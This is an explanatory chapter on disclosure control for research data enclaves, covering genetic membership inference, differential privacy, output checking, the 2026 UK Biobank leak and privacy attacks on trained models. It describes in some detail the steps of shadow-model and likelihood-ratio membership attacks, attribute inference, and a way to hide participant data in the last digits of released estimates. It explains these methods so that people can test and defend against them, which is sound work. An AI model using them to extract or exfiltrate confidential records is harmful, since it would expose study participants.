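Homer, Szelinger and colleagues demonstrated this with genetic data in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008). They developed their method to detect one person's DNA in forensic samples that mix many people's, but it also worked on the summary statistics of medical studies. These studies used to publish how common each genetic variant was among their participants, often for hundreds of thousands of variants. The figures looked safe because they were averages over large groups.

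Suppose a variant has a frequency of 30% in the general population and 31% among a study's participants. A woman who carries two copies has a frequency of 100%, which is slightly closer to the participants' figure, while a woman who carries none is slightly closer to the general population's. An attacker learns almost nothing from one variant, since the difference is mostly chance. But if a woman took part in the study, her DNA moved every frequency slightly towards her own. Over hundreds of thousands of variants, the chance differences largely cancel out and her contribution remains. Homer and colleagues could detect a person whose DNA made up less than 0.1% of a mixture.

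The attacker must already have the woman's genetic data and frequencies for a similar population. Even so, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, removed such statistics from open access in 2008, and researchers had to apply to see them. In November 2018 the National Institutes of Health reopened most of them. The attack still worked, but the agency had reconsidered how likely anyone was to use it and how much harm it would do, and concluded that the scientific benefit outweighed a small risk to privacy. It kept the controls for studies it considered sensitive, such as those of a stigmatised condition or a small, isolated population.

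Cohen and colleagues note that membership inference can succeed even when the errors are too large for Dinur and Nissim's practical reconstruction attack.

### A budget for privacy loss

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a released result can depend on any one person's data. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* presents it as a response to a problem that remains even if an institution fully controls who has access to information, where it goes and what people use it for. An enclave with perfect security and honest researchers would still have this problem, because it exists to release results.

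Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain person and the other does not. A method M, which adds random noise to its results, is differentially private with loss ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including the person in the data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so a reader can learn very little from the result about whether the person is in the data.

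The losses add up. If one release has a loss of ε₁ and another from the same data has a loss of ε₂, the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. An institution can therefore set a total in advance and treat it as a budget. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman is in a dataset, and each release has a loss of 0.1:

| Releases | Total loss ε | Largest factor e^ε | Outsider's belief after the releases, at most |
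|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

These are worst cases, and more refined statistical methods often give a lower total. The limit applies whatever else the outsider knows and however they combine the results. Gong's *Privacy and Disclosure Methods and Designs* lists the adding up of losses among the principles of formal privacy, along with the rule that further processing of a protected result can't weaken its protection.

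This protection makes results less accurate. A standard method for protecting a count adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. If a researcher wants 100 counts from her sample of 3,000 people and splits a total budget of 1 evenly among them, each count gets an ε of 0.01 and is off by 100 on average. Under the 30-to-1 rule, she could ask an officer to approve the same 100 counts with only rounding.

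The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census publications after the reconstruction experiment. The Department of Commerce's June order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), banned added noise, prioritized accuracy and allowed figures to be withheld only as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the ban also covers swapping, the protection it used in 2010. That leaves the Bureau to publish fewer and less detailed figures. APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data, expects rural areas, tribal areas and neighborhoods to lose the most. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, object that the order moves protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau's own experiments had found insufficient.

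To use a privacy budget, an enclave would have to change how it checks outputs. Differential privacy is a property of the method that produced a result, so a checker can't establish it by examining a table or a trained model and would have to verify the program that added the noise. The enclave would also need one account for each dataset, covering every project that uses it, whereas the US tracking sheet covers one project. Results already released without noise generally have no finite ε, so the enclave could limit the privacy loss from future releases but could not calculate the total.

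## Who checks, by what standard, and what checking assumes about researchers

Suppose an enclave requires at least 10 people in every group, and a researcher asks to release a table showing that six people in a national survey keep bees. The table fails, although it is hard to see how it could harm anyone, while the two averages that revealed one villager's pay of £300,000 would both pass. An enclave has to decide whether its reviewers may overrule the threshold in such cases, and whether they should lean towards release or refusal when unsure.

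### Fixed rules and judgement

In a rules-based system, reviewers apply the thresholds as written. Researchers can work out in advance what will pass, two reviewers should reach the same decision, and the enclave can tell the data's owner exactly what it lets out. Reviewers need little statistical training, and a program can do much of the checking. But thresholds strict enough for the most sensitive data also block many harmless results, and the example of the villager's pay shows that they can still let a harmful one through.

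In a principles-based system, the thresholds are only a starting point. A reviewer may release an output that fails them if the researcher can explain why it is harmless, and may refuse one that passes. Ritchie and colleagues give reviewers simple rules for each group of statistics, along with advice on what to consider when a researcher asks for an exception. They also describe a procedure they call the Decision Tree of Doom, which has five questions:

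1. Do you know what you are looking at?
2. Does it meet the rules?
3. Is it important?
4. Is it potentially disclosive?
5. Do any special factors need a policy decision?

It makes sense to ask whether a figure is important before asking whether it is risky to release. If the researcher doesn't need a separate figure for six beekeepers, she can merge them with people who have other hobbies, and nobody has to spend time working out whether the six are identifiable.

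Relying on judgement also has drawbacks. The enclave must train its reviewers well and keep them, and two reviewers may disagree about the same table. Researchers who argue persuasively may get more output released. The US centers combine rules with judgement. An officer works within set limits, and the Disclosure Review Board uses its judgement on cases that cross them. This division seems sensible when few requests are unusual, but it would work less well if most were.

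### Which way to lean

Ritchie and colleagues distinguish default-closed reviewers, who refuse to release an output until someone shows that it carries no meaningful risk, from default-open reviewers, who release it unless someone shows a meaningful risk. In theory both release the same outputs, but a default-closed reviewer will probably take longer and need more discussion with the researcher.

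Ritchie and colleagues prefer default-open review because nobody can prove that re-identification is impossible. If a researcher shows that one way of identifying a person fails, a nervous reviewer can always think of another. They suspect that people who keep asking "what if?" often want someone else to make the decision. They also consider statistical models of re-identification risk generally meaningless, because the models can't represent what an attacker already knows.

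Their alternative is "chain-of-events" reasoning. The reviewer assumes at first that there is no risk, then looks for specific events that could lead to a breach and asks how plausible those events are. Their example is a graph of people's hourly wages against their ages, in which one 45-year-old earns far more than the rest. The reviewer would ask how a reader could find out who this person is.

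- The data might all come from one company, where everyone knows that the chief executive earns the most.
- The paper might say elsewhere that all the highest earners are lawyers, or that they all live in West London.
- The woman might tell a friend that she took part in the survey and suggest that he look for her.

A reviewer can check the first two possibilities by finding out where the data came from and reading the rest of the paper. If either is true, the reviewer has a good reason to ask for a different graph. The third is possible but weak, because the graph includes many 45-year-olds and the friend would have to guess which one was the person they knew.

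The case for default-closed review is that a reviewer can consider only the routes to disclosure that she knows about. Before Homer and colleagues published their attack in 2008, a reviewer would have found no plausible way to get from a table of genetic frequencies to any participant. By then, many such tables were already public, and nobody can take back a published table. In 2018, however, the US National Institutes of Health judged that people were unlikely to use the attack and reopened access to most of these statistics, reasoning much as Ritchie and colleagues recommend.

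Default-open review seems right for tables and regressions because statisticians have spent decades looking for ways to extract confidential facts from them. If a reviewer who knows that work can't think of a plausible way for an output to reveal one, that is good evidence that the output is safe. It is much weaker evidence when few people have tried to attack that kind of output.

### The assumption of honesty

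Both defaults assume that the researcher describes the output truthfully. Ritchie and colleagues design output checking only for honest mistakes. They leave out "bad hat" actors because a reviewer probably couldn't detect a researcher who deliberately falsified results to smuggle out confidential information, and because the checks on people should keep such researchers out.

As an example of the first reason, a dishonest researcher could label one man's salary as the average for 400 people. The reviewer would ask how many people were behind the figure, and the researcher would give a false number. The US network asks for the programs behind each result, so an officer could in principle run them again, but someone willing to falsify a count could also write a misleading program.

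She could hide much more than one salary. Suppose she has 5,000 estimates to release, the most that a US officer can normally approve from one sample, and each has four significant digits. She leaves the first two digits alone so that the tables look ordinary to the reviewer, and uses the last two as a code. Two digits can take 100 values, so each estimate could carry about 6.6 bits. All 5,000 could carry about 33,000 bits, enough for ten yes-or-no facts about each of 3,300 people.

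Limits on the number and precision of results thus also limit how much a researcher could deliberately smuggle out, although enclaves adopted them for other reasons. A file of model weights could carry much more, since even a small adapter contains tens of thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance what most of them should be.

The second reason depends on how well an enclave vets people and whether only those people use the system. Vetting also tends to happen once, while a project may last for years. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that this kind of trust-based review before access has ethical and operational limits, and that oversight should supplement it for as long as researchers use the data.

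It is reasonable to assume that researchers are honest when they produce ordinary statistics. Most have no motive to steal records and would risk their careers by doing so, and a system that treated every table as a possible way to smuggle out data could hardly release anything. But the assumption depends on researchers' motives, so it becomes less safe as the enclave's contents become more valuable to outsiders.

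### Software that checks during the analysis

Much of a reviewer's work is arithmetic that a program can do. ACRO (Automatic Checking of Research Outputs) does these calculations while the researcher is still working. It began as an add-on to Stata, a statistics package, and the SACRO project later rebuilt it for other languages and added a viewer for reviewers.

Suppose a researcher uses ACRO's version of the usual command to make a table of average wages by region and occupation. The program produces the table and uses the same records to count the people in each cell and test whether one or two of them dominate it. (For a regression, it calculates the residual degrees of freedom.) If a cell contains only six people and the threshold is 10, the program marks the table as failing and identifies the cell. She can have the program blank out the cell, merge some occupations and try again, or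 keep the table and write down why she needs an exception. Fixing a table at this stage is much easier than fixing it weeks later, after a reviewer has sent it back.

When the researcher has finished, ACRO saves the outputs she selected, the command that produced each one, the result of every test and her requests for exceptions. The reviewer opens all this in the viewer and accepts or rejects each output. The reviewer no longer has to ask for the counts or take the researcher's word for them.

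The reviewer still has to decide about exceptions and judge whether a zero reveals something. A program can detect that no one in a group earns above the median, but it can't easily determine whether this would surprise a reader. Comparing the output with other outputs and with published tables also remains largely the reviewer's job, as does checking anything the researcher made without ACRO's commands. A program that counts rows can also overcount people. If five people each appear in the data once a year for two years, they fill 10 rows and will pass a threshold of 10 unless someone notices.

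DataSHIELD, a system that medical researchers use to analyse data held at several institutions, checks outputs automatically, without a human reviewer. Each institution keeps its records on its own server, and researchers send commands from outside. The server runs only functions from an approved list, and each function has built-in disclosure rules that determine whether it returns a summary or blocks the request. By default, the rules block tables with a cell of one or two people and regressions with more than about one coefficient for every three observations. With 300 people, the regression limit allows 99 coefficients, while the common minimum of 10 residual degrees of freedom would allow 290.

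Automated checking gives researchers answers in seconds, and there is no reviewer to get tired or give in to a persuasive argument. But researchers can use only methods that have already been written and approved, and they have no one to whom they can explain why a count of six beekeepers is harmless. Someone may also be able to combine the answers to many permitted questions, with no reviewer to notice the pattern. The approach suits a consortium that runs the same few analyses on many datasets better than it suits an economist trying a new method.

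There are few published measurements of how well any of these systems work. An enclave could measure this with fairly little effort by adding outputs with known problems to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Where two people check every output, it could also record how often they disagree. The closest thing to an error rate comes from the exam for output checkers, in which the vast majority of candidates failed to see that a regression was really a table of averages.

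That result suggests that a second reviewer may add less than one would hope. If two reviewers each missed one problem in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss one in a hundred. But if four out of five reviewers don't recognise a certain kind of problem, both members of a pair will miss it about 64% of the time. A program would detect saturated regressions more reliably than either reviewer, but only if it included a test for them.

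*How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) reports that a DARE UK survey found that the vast majority of British enclaves still rely on manual checks. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, for example, describes a team that reviews each request by hand, checking that the findings fit the aims of the study and contain no data on individuals.

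### UK Biobank before the sale listings

UK Biobank had nothing of this kind. Its *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* permits researchers to download only summary results, such as graphs and aggregated statistics. Jefferson and Smith conclude that UK Biobank relied more on its contracts with researchers than on controls built into the platform.

According to UK Biobank's investigators, UK Biobank, the health service in England and the government agreed in 2025 that records from family doctors would not be available on UK Biobank's platform until output checks were in place. Researchers could meanwhile continue to use the other health data there without such checks. In March 2026, *Annex 4 UK Biobank*, by the British medical confidentiality campaign group medConfidential, described the platform as "seemingly without output checking" and said that nobody independent had assessed it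 against the Five Safes.

The first problems to become public were accidental. Journals increasingly encourage researchers to publish their code, and during 2025 some researchers mistakenly included participant data in the files they posted. UK Biobank suspended a major US university's access because a researcher there had been careless. After *The Guardian* reported on the problem in March 2026, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote to assure participants that in 14 years there had been no evidence of anyone being identified against their will (Collins, 2026).

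UK Biobank now searches public websites for stray data every day, including GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where people share trained models. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* describes two stages. A fast scan first checks every version of every file for patterns such as participants' ID numbers. A group of AI agents then reads the suspicious projects, works out what each one is for, and judges whether it exposes real participant data. People confirm the findings before UK Biobank asks for a file's removal or forces it by law. Researchers must also run a checking program on their files before posting them.

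UK Biobank expects to find stray data within 24 hours, but the policy gives no figures for how often the AI agents miss real data or raise false alarms. Scanning after publication is also a poor substitute for checking at the airlock, because anyone can copy a file before the scan finds it.

### The exports and the closure

The sale listings followed within weeks. An anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about participant data for sale on Xianyu, which the Chinese company Alibaba owns. UK Biobank searched the site and found two more listings. It reported the breach to the British government on 20 April, according to a health minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Merron, 2026, *UK Biobank*). Alibaba took the listings down and set up automatic searches for new ones.

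UK Biobank traced the two exports made through borrowed accounts to a postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital and a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital. The remaining listing involved a project at two other hospitals. UK Biobank believes all three exports were modified tables of data on individual participants, but its own investigators acknowledge that they had little opportunity to verify the story independently. It banned the project investigators and their institutions from further access.

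Ministers told Parliament that accredited institutions had obtained the data legitimately and then misused them. medConfidential's *reply to smc exchange* (2026) blames the platform's design instead. It argues that UK Biobank announced the end of downloads in 2024 while its new platform still had a working download function, and so "swapped one download service for another". This seems the better explanation of why the data could leave so easily. If nobody checks the files that researchers download as results, the rule against downloading participant data works only for people who choose to follow it.

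In June, an Oversight Committee of UK Biobank committee members and outside experts made nine recommendations. The most relevant is to stop all future downloads of data on individual participants. The Committee also wants controls on what researchers can bring into the platform, a security team that actively looks for misuse, tougher sanctions, and a review of how UK Biobank grants access. Another recommendation concerns the data that researchers downloaded before the platform became compulsory. An airlock has no effect on those copies, so UK Biobank must get researchers to delete them and audit whether they have.

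The Committee also wants outside research into the risk of re-identification, because it finds the existing work short of "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". Ritchie and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that estimates of this risk can mean much. The Committee may get useful estimates for particular attacks, such as matching the records against a genealogy website, but probably not a single probability that covers everything an attacker might know.

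Researchers had reason to worry about an overreaction. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised the Committee for resisting the temptation to "treat every researcher as a risk", which would have severely hampered research.

The government responded more broadly on 2 July by publishing the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance for government-funded organisations that hold human genetic data. It covers how to decide who gets access, which cyber and personnel security requirements apply, and what to consider in applications from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) summarises the approach as secure environments, controls on international access, and protective measures based on the Five Safes. The attention to personnel security and foreign applications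 suggests that the government doesn't want to rely on output checks alone.

Jefferson and Smith would go further and have an independent body accredit every secure environment for health data. Britain has around 100 of them, and the operators of each one now decide how strict to be. Scotland already accredits its own, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits environments for data outside health.

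### The new checks

UK Biobank planned to start letting researchers back onto the platform in September. *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* listed three conditions: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each researcher's institution had to meet its obligations, including deleting old data. Anything leaving the platform would have to go through an airlock.

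The reopening took longer than planned. According to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine Caixin, Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform compliant. Caixin reported in mid-November that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health service data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December meeting on the staged reopening and what they will be able to take off the platform.

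The main difficulty is scale. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that manual checks would take around 80 people working full-time. It therefore wants an automated airlock in which AI assesses whether large files contain results or participant data.

Distinguishing results from data is a narrower task than output checking as statisticians understand it. A table showing one person with a rare disease is a results file, and so is a pair of averages for groups that differ by one person. A program could classify both correctly and release them, and a reader could still learn something about a participant. UK Biobank may add the usual statistical tests, and it already has rules on minimum group sizes for published results. But a system that only distinguished results from data would leave researchers to apply those rules themselves.

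### Whether a check would have stopped the exports

A reviewer would very probably have recognised a file with one row per participant, even if the exporter had removed the ID numbers or renamed the columns. An automated check should detect it too, because small changes can't easily disguise the file's general shape.

Other parts of the process might have helped as much as the inspection. At the US centers, the lead researcher must approve every request before a reviewer sees it. If UK Biobank had required this, the postgraduate with a borrowed account would have needed approval from someone who knew the postgraduate was not on the project. An airlock also keeps a copy of what leaves, which makes it easier to find the person responsible and may deter people who expect to be caught.

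A careful thief could still get data past the checks. Genetic studies routinely produce files with estimates for millions of variants. Suppose someone with access to the platform ran a real study of ten million variants and replaced the last two digits of each estimate with coded data about participants. At 6.6 bits per estimate, the file could carry about 66 million bits, or roughly 130 yes-or-no facts about each of half a million participants. It would still be a results file by any reasonable test, and most of its estimates would be almost correct.

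This would take some skill. The people behind the Xianyu listings didn't need such a method because nobody was checking, and we can't know how many of them would have tried something harder. The Committee's expectation that the incident "should no longer be possible" is therefore fair only for the same export by the same means. To stop a more skilful person with a login and a motive, UK Biobank has to rely on knowing who is using each account, watching what they do, and the threat of a ban.

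### Trained models at UK Biobank

A model trained on the platform would presumably have to pass through the new airlock like any other file. UK Biobank's public plans for the checks don't cover how a reviewer or a program would assess a model. The automated system is supposed to distinguish tables of results from lists of participants, and a file of weights is neither.

The existing terms leave the decision to researchers. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, a researcher who trains a model on participant data may share it with others, but must first determine whether anyone could use it to do one of three things:

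- retrieve actual data on participants, in whole or in part
- generate equivalent data, real or synthetic
- create a research environment comparable to having the data

If any of these is possible, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as the same as giving direct access to the data, which it forbids. Researchers must also return to UK Biobank the parameters they derived from the data, and it can make those parameters available to other approved researchers.

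UK Biobank is stricter about synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. Researchers may post synthetic data on a public website only if they generated them from summary statistics or by simulations that don't need individual records. This rule is easier to apply because it depends on how researchers made the data, so nobody has to work out what an attacker could recover from them.

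Some of the researchers who train the largest models may also be able to bypass the airlock. UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption* lets researchers request temporary downloads of specific data if they need more computing power than the platform offers, including the specialised chips used to train AI. If this exemption is still available after the reopening, those researchers would train their models outside the platform, where no reviewer would see the weights before publication.

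UK Biobank's terms for trained models assume that researchers are honest and that they can tell whether a model can reproduce participants' data. Researchers can usually count the people in a table, but even an honest one may not know whether her model has this problem, and the terms don't specify a test for it.

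## Why a trained model is a harder output to check

UK Biobank asks researchers to judge whether a model trained on participants' data could reveal those data, which professional output checkers would also struggle to do. A table usually contains a few dozen figures, each describing a group of people whom the checker can count, but a model may contain billions of weights, and hardly any correspond to a group that anyone could name.

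### What a saved model contains

According to *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), the file in which researchers save a model's weights can also include the settings they chose, the names of the variables, and the state of the training program when it stopped. That saved state lets someone resume the training later.

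Some model files also contain training records. The k-nearest-neighbours method predicts a patient's outcome by finding the most similar patients in the training data, so the file has to include every training record. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups, keeps the records that determine where the boundary lies. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether hospital patients will survive. The model was built from public, anonymised data and contained exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records, which could not be deleted because the model wouldn't work without them.

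Even a regression can cause this problem. Its coefficients are normally safe statistics, but a common command in R, a statistics package, saves the training data in the same file by default. A checker who approved the coefficients and released the file would also release the records. DARE UK tells checkers to compare the size of a model file with the size of the data, since a file about as large as the data may well contain the data. Some large neural networks are an exception, because they can have more weights than there are records.

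Stored records are fairly easy to find if the checker knows the type of model, but memorisation is much harder to detect. Training can reduce a model's errors by fitting a general pattern, such as a higher risk of stroke among older smokers, or by fitting the peculiarities of one patient's record, such as that of the only 34-year-old with a certain combination of blood results. A model has memorised something about that patient if its weights depend on details no other record would have supplied. Larger models have more room for such details, and nobody can find them by reading the weights.

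Decision trees are an intermediate case. A decision tree uses a series of tests to sort people into groups, called leaves. A checker could count the people in each leaf, much as she would for each cell of a table. But a random forest combines many trees, and a person who shares a leaf with nine others in every tree may still be the only one with that combination of leaves. Comparing two tables poses a similar problem, but a forest may contain hundreds of trees.

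### Three kinds of attack

Membership inference, which Homer and colleagues carried out with genetic frequencies, also works on trained models. In one of DARE UK's invented case studies, researchers train a model to predict which drug users are at risk of insolvency, so that charities can help them. The model gives probabilities close to 75% or 25% for people who took part in the study and about 50% for everyone else. A recruitment agency obtains the model, notices the pattern among a few people who have said publicly that they took part, and stops interviewing candidates whose results are near 75% or 25%. Everyone in the study was a drug user, so the agency has learned something very damaging about these candidates without seeing any records.

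The agency needed three things: the model's probabilities, each candidate's details in the form the model expects, and some known participants. An attacker who knows no participants can work out the pattern in another way:

1. Collect or invent data that resemble the training data.
2. Train an imitation of the model, called a shadow model, on part of these data.
3. Compare the shadow model's confidence on the records used to train it with its confidence on the rest.
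4. Enter the target's details into the real model and see which pattern the result fits.

A stronger version, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), accounts for how easy each person's outcome is to predict. The attacker trains many models, some with the target's record and some without. Suppose the models trained without a woman's record give her actual diagnosis a probability of about 60%, and those trained with it give about 90%. If the released model gives 91%, her record was probably in the training data. If her diagnosis is so easy to predict that every model gives 99%, the attacker can't tell whether her record was used.

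Attribute inference fills in a missing fact about someone. In another DARE UK case study, the attacker knows that a Member of Parliament is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma, but doesn't know his weight or blood pressure. The hospital's model uses four categories of weight and five of blood pressure, so the attacker tries all 20 combinations. The model's confidence is 93.8% for one combination and 57.7% for the next best, so the attacker concludes that the first is correct. The model was trained on only 200 patients, and a much larger dataset would have included more people like the MP.

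Any useful model lets people make guesses of this kind, even about patients who were never in the data. DARE UK's team therefore compares how often the guesses are right for training records and for other records. If they are right for 30% of both, the model has captured only a general pattern. If they are right for 45% of the training records and 30% of the others, a ratio of 1.5, the model is revealing something specific to the people in the training data.

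This test can miss class disclosure, in which an output reveals something about every member of a group. Suppose a model shows that all men aged 45 to 55 who came for treatment had traces of cocaine. That prediction may be equally accurate for men outside the training data, in which case the ratio would be about 1 and the model would pass. A table showing the same thing would fail the check for class disclosure.

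In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers details or whole records they didn't already have. Someone with access to a language model can prompt it repeatedly and look for passages that seem to be real training text. Other attacks need the weights. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) cite researchers who reconstructed a significant part of the training data from the weights of a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories. They warn that a test based on membership inference doesn't cover everything that releasing weights exposes.

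It is unclear how much of this happens outside research. DARE UK's team searched the literature in 2022 and found no example of a data breach from a trained model, but thought this was because few people had yet trained models on health data. Membership inference is also less useful to an attacker than its success rate suggests. If 1% of a population is in the training data, and an attack flags 80% of them but also 20% of everyone else, only about 4% of the people it flags are in the data. Brännvall and colleagues also cite a review by Jebreel and colleagues, which set five conditions for a membership attack to be a real threat and found no attack that met them all.

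These are good reasons not to treat every model as a breach. But an attack with a low average success rate can still succeed almost every time against a few people, and an enclave has promised confidentiality to each of them.

### From no tools to a million experiments

Enclaves were poorly prepared for such attacks. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues report that researchers interviewed staff at 14 British and 6 foreign enclaves and found that none had mature processes or tools for checking models. The staff relied on some manual checking, but Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues consider this likely to be inadequate, because a model may be unsafe even if a checker sees nothing disclosive in it.

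The first systematic response was GRAIMATTER, a short DARE UK-funded project that published its recommendations in September 2022. The team ran 1,066,950 experiments, training seven kinds of model on open health datasets with widely varied settings and then attacking the trained models.

In some of these attacks, the attacker built a shadow model from similar records, synthetic data, or unrelated data on breast cancer. In the "worst-case" attack, the attacker already knew, for half of the sample, which records were in the training data, and had to guess for the other half. A real attacker who knew that much wouldn't need to attack the model, but the test was meant to estimate the most that anyone could achieve, including with methods that didn't exist yet. It revealed risks in many models that had looked safe under the more realistic attacks.

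The team also found that the same settings could be safe on one dataset and dangerous on another. With some random forest settings, an attack did no better than guessing on one dataset but separated members from non-members perfectly on another. An enclave therefore can't approve a type of model once and for all, as it can with regression coefficients. Someone has to test each model on the data used to train it.

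DARE UK accordingly recommends that enclaves set aside some records before a project starts and never give them to the researchers. At the end, the researchers hand over the model in an open format, the complete training code, and their own estimate of how well the model performs. The staff then make several checks:

- They run the model on the records they set aside. If it does much worse than the researchers reported, it has probably fitted the peculiarities of its training data, a fault called overfitting.
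- They read the code to see whether it trains the model as described and whether it stores any records.
- They simulate attacks, and look at the results for the most exposed people as well as the average.

DARE UK asks for extra protection for neural networks and for models that store records. For example, researchers could train these models on aggregated data or use differential privacy.

The recommendations also cover researchers who deliberately hide records in the weights, which ordinary output checking assumes they won't do. Reading the code would help only if that code actually produced the model. Staff could be more confident if they ran the training themselves and released their own copy, but this would be expensive for a large model, and they would still need to understand the code.

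Checking a trained model takes expertise that most enclaves lack. DARE UK thinks a few days' training might be enough for someone very experienced in machine learning, but probably not for anyone else. It suggests that enclaves share a pool of specialists, since it expects requests to release models to be rare compared with requests for ordinary statistics.

### SACRO-ML

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, free software that implements many of these recommendations and does for models roughly what ACRO does for tables.

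Suppose a researcher wants to train a random forest on hospital records. She uses SACRO-ML's version of the usual command, and the program compares her settings with the enclave's limits. The standard software lets a leaf contain a single patient, for example, while the enclave may require at least five. If her settings break a limit, the program warns her before she spends time on training. She can override the warning, but the checker will see that she did. The program blocks the k-nearest-neighbours method entirely.

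After training, the program records the finished model. When the researcher asks to release it, the program checks for any changes she has made since. DARE UK gives an example in which someone trained a model with a minimum of two people per leaf, then changed the recorded setting to ten to make the model look safer than it was. The program detected the difference and recommended against release.

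It then simulates three attacks: LiRA, the worst-case membership attack, and a worst-case attribute attack that tries each variable in turn. Finally, it writes a report for the checker, who makes the decision.

This means the checker doesn't have to know which of dozens of settings are dangerous, and the enclave can update its limits as researchers learn more. But while ACRO's report can show that a cell contains six people, SACRO-ML's shows how often a certain attack succeeded. The checker has to decide how much risk that represents, and there is no agreed standard for doing so.

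### Screening models in stages

LiRA takes a lot of computation because the attacker typically has to train 50 to 100 extra models. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, tested whether checks that need less computation could identify risky models first. They studied decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. Their six datasets included one on 1,776 intensive-care patients and another on 1,177 people with heart failure. They tried about 73,600 combinations of dataset, method and settings. For each one, they randomly split the data ten times and ran LiRA with 100 extra models.

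The first stage checks only the settings, before training. Preen and Smith used the intensive-care results to derive simple rules for recognising the riskiest fifth of settings. One rule flags deep trees that can end in very small groups. On the other five datasets, the rules correctly classified an average of 91% of settings for decision trees, 95% for random forests and 94% for XGBoost. Accuracy is a somewhat generous measure here, because labelling every setting low-risk would have been right 80% of the time. But the decision-tree rules still identified between 86% and 98% of the riskiest settings on each new dataset.

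Avoiding those settings reduced accuracy only slightly. On one dataset, excluding the risky random forests lowered the best accuracy score by 0.005 and the attack's score by 0.13. Both scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. At least for models of this type, researchers don't always have to give up much accuracy to protect privacy.

The second stage adapts the checks used for tables and regressions to the finished model. These checks test whether there are enough records for the number of values the model had to learn, whether each prediction applies to a large enough group of people, and whether the model ever makes a nearly certain prediction about someone, which might amount to class disclosure. They take much less computation than an attack because they need only the model and its training data.

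LiRA almost always showed some sign of vulnerability in models that failed the checks in the first two stages, and often in models that passed them. A checker can therefore use those stages to send a model back, but not to approve one. Models that pass still have to go through the computationally demanding LiRA attack.

LiRA's results were also hard to interpret. When Preen and Smith allowed it to wrongly flag one non-member in 100, it had more successes than luck would explain in only 451 of the 73,600 combinations. When they allowed one in 1,000, the number fell to 97. Another measure, which compares the records the attack is most and least sure about, gave significant results in most cases. Part of the difficulty is that the datasets were small. One had only 583 people, so one in 1,000 was less than one person.

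### What a failed attack proves

When a simulated attack finds nothing, the model may be safe or the attack may be too weak. Brännvall and colleagues argue that enclaves should, like laboratories, establish what a test can detect before relying on its results.

Evidence about a model can be formal, empirical or indirect. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, and holds against any attacker. Empirical evidence comes from simulated attacks. Indirect evidence includes the size of the model, the amount of training data, and whether the model performs better on its training records than on new ones. Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health data, relies largely on indirect evidence. It asks anyone who wants to export a model to answer 28 questions, only one of which is about testing the model against attacks.

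Indirect evidence is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model does much better on its training records than on new ones, an attacker can exploit the gap, but a model without a gap may still have memorised the records of a few unusual people. Indirect evidence might be enough for a regression with a handful of coefficients fitted to several thousand patients, since statisticians already understand the risks of releasing one, but it is much weaker for a neural network.

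Brännvall and colleagues want the tester to report an attack test's detection limit, bias and uncertainty. The detection limit is the smallest leak the test reliably finds. Bias is a systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate leakage. Uncertainty is how much the result could vary by chance.

Their example shows why the detection limit matters. If a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000 and a checker applies it to 1,000 training records, she should expect about one flag even when the model reveals nothing. She would get three or more by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5% of harmless models, she has to ignore any result with fewer than four flags.

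Now suppose the model does expose some people, and the test flags every one of them. The false flags still occur as well, so her chance of reaching four depends on how many people are exposed:

| People exposed | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

She would therefore miss a single exposed person 92% of the time, even if the attack flagged every exposed record. Real attacks are less sensitive. If the attack flags only half of the exposed people, at least 12 people must be exposed for her to have a 95% chance of an alarm, and if it flags one in ten, at least 67 must be exposed.

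A bigger dataset doesn't solve the problem. A test on more records can detect a smaller percentage of exposed people, but it can also miss a larger number of them. Brännvall and colleagues also calculate the limit with the number of exposed people varying by chance. For an attack that flags every exposed record, this limit is about 7 people in a dataset of 1,000 and about 36 in a dataset of 100,000.

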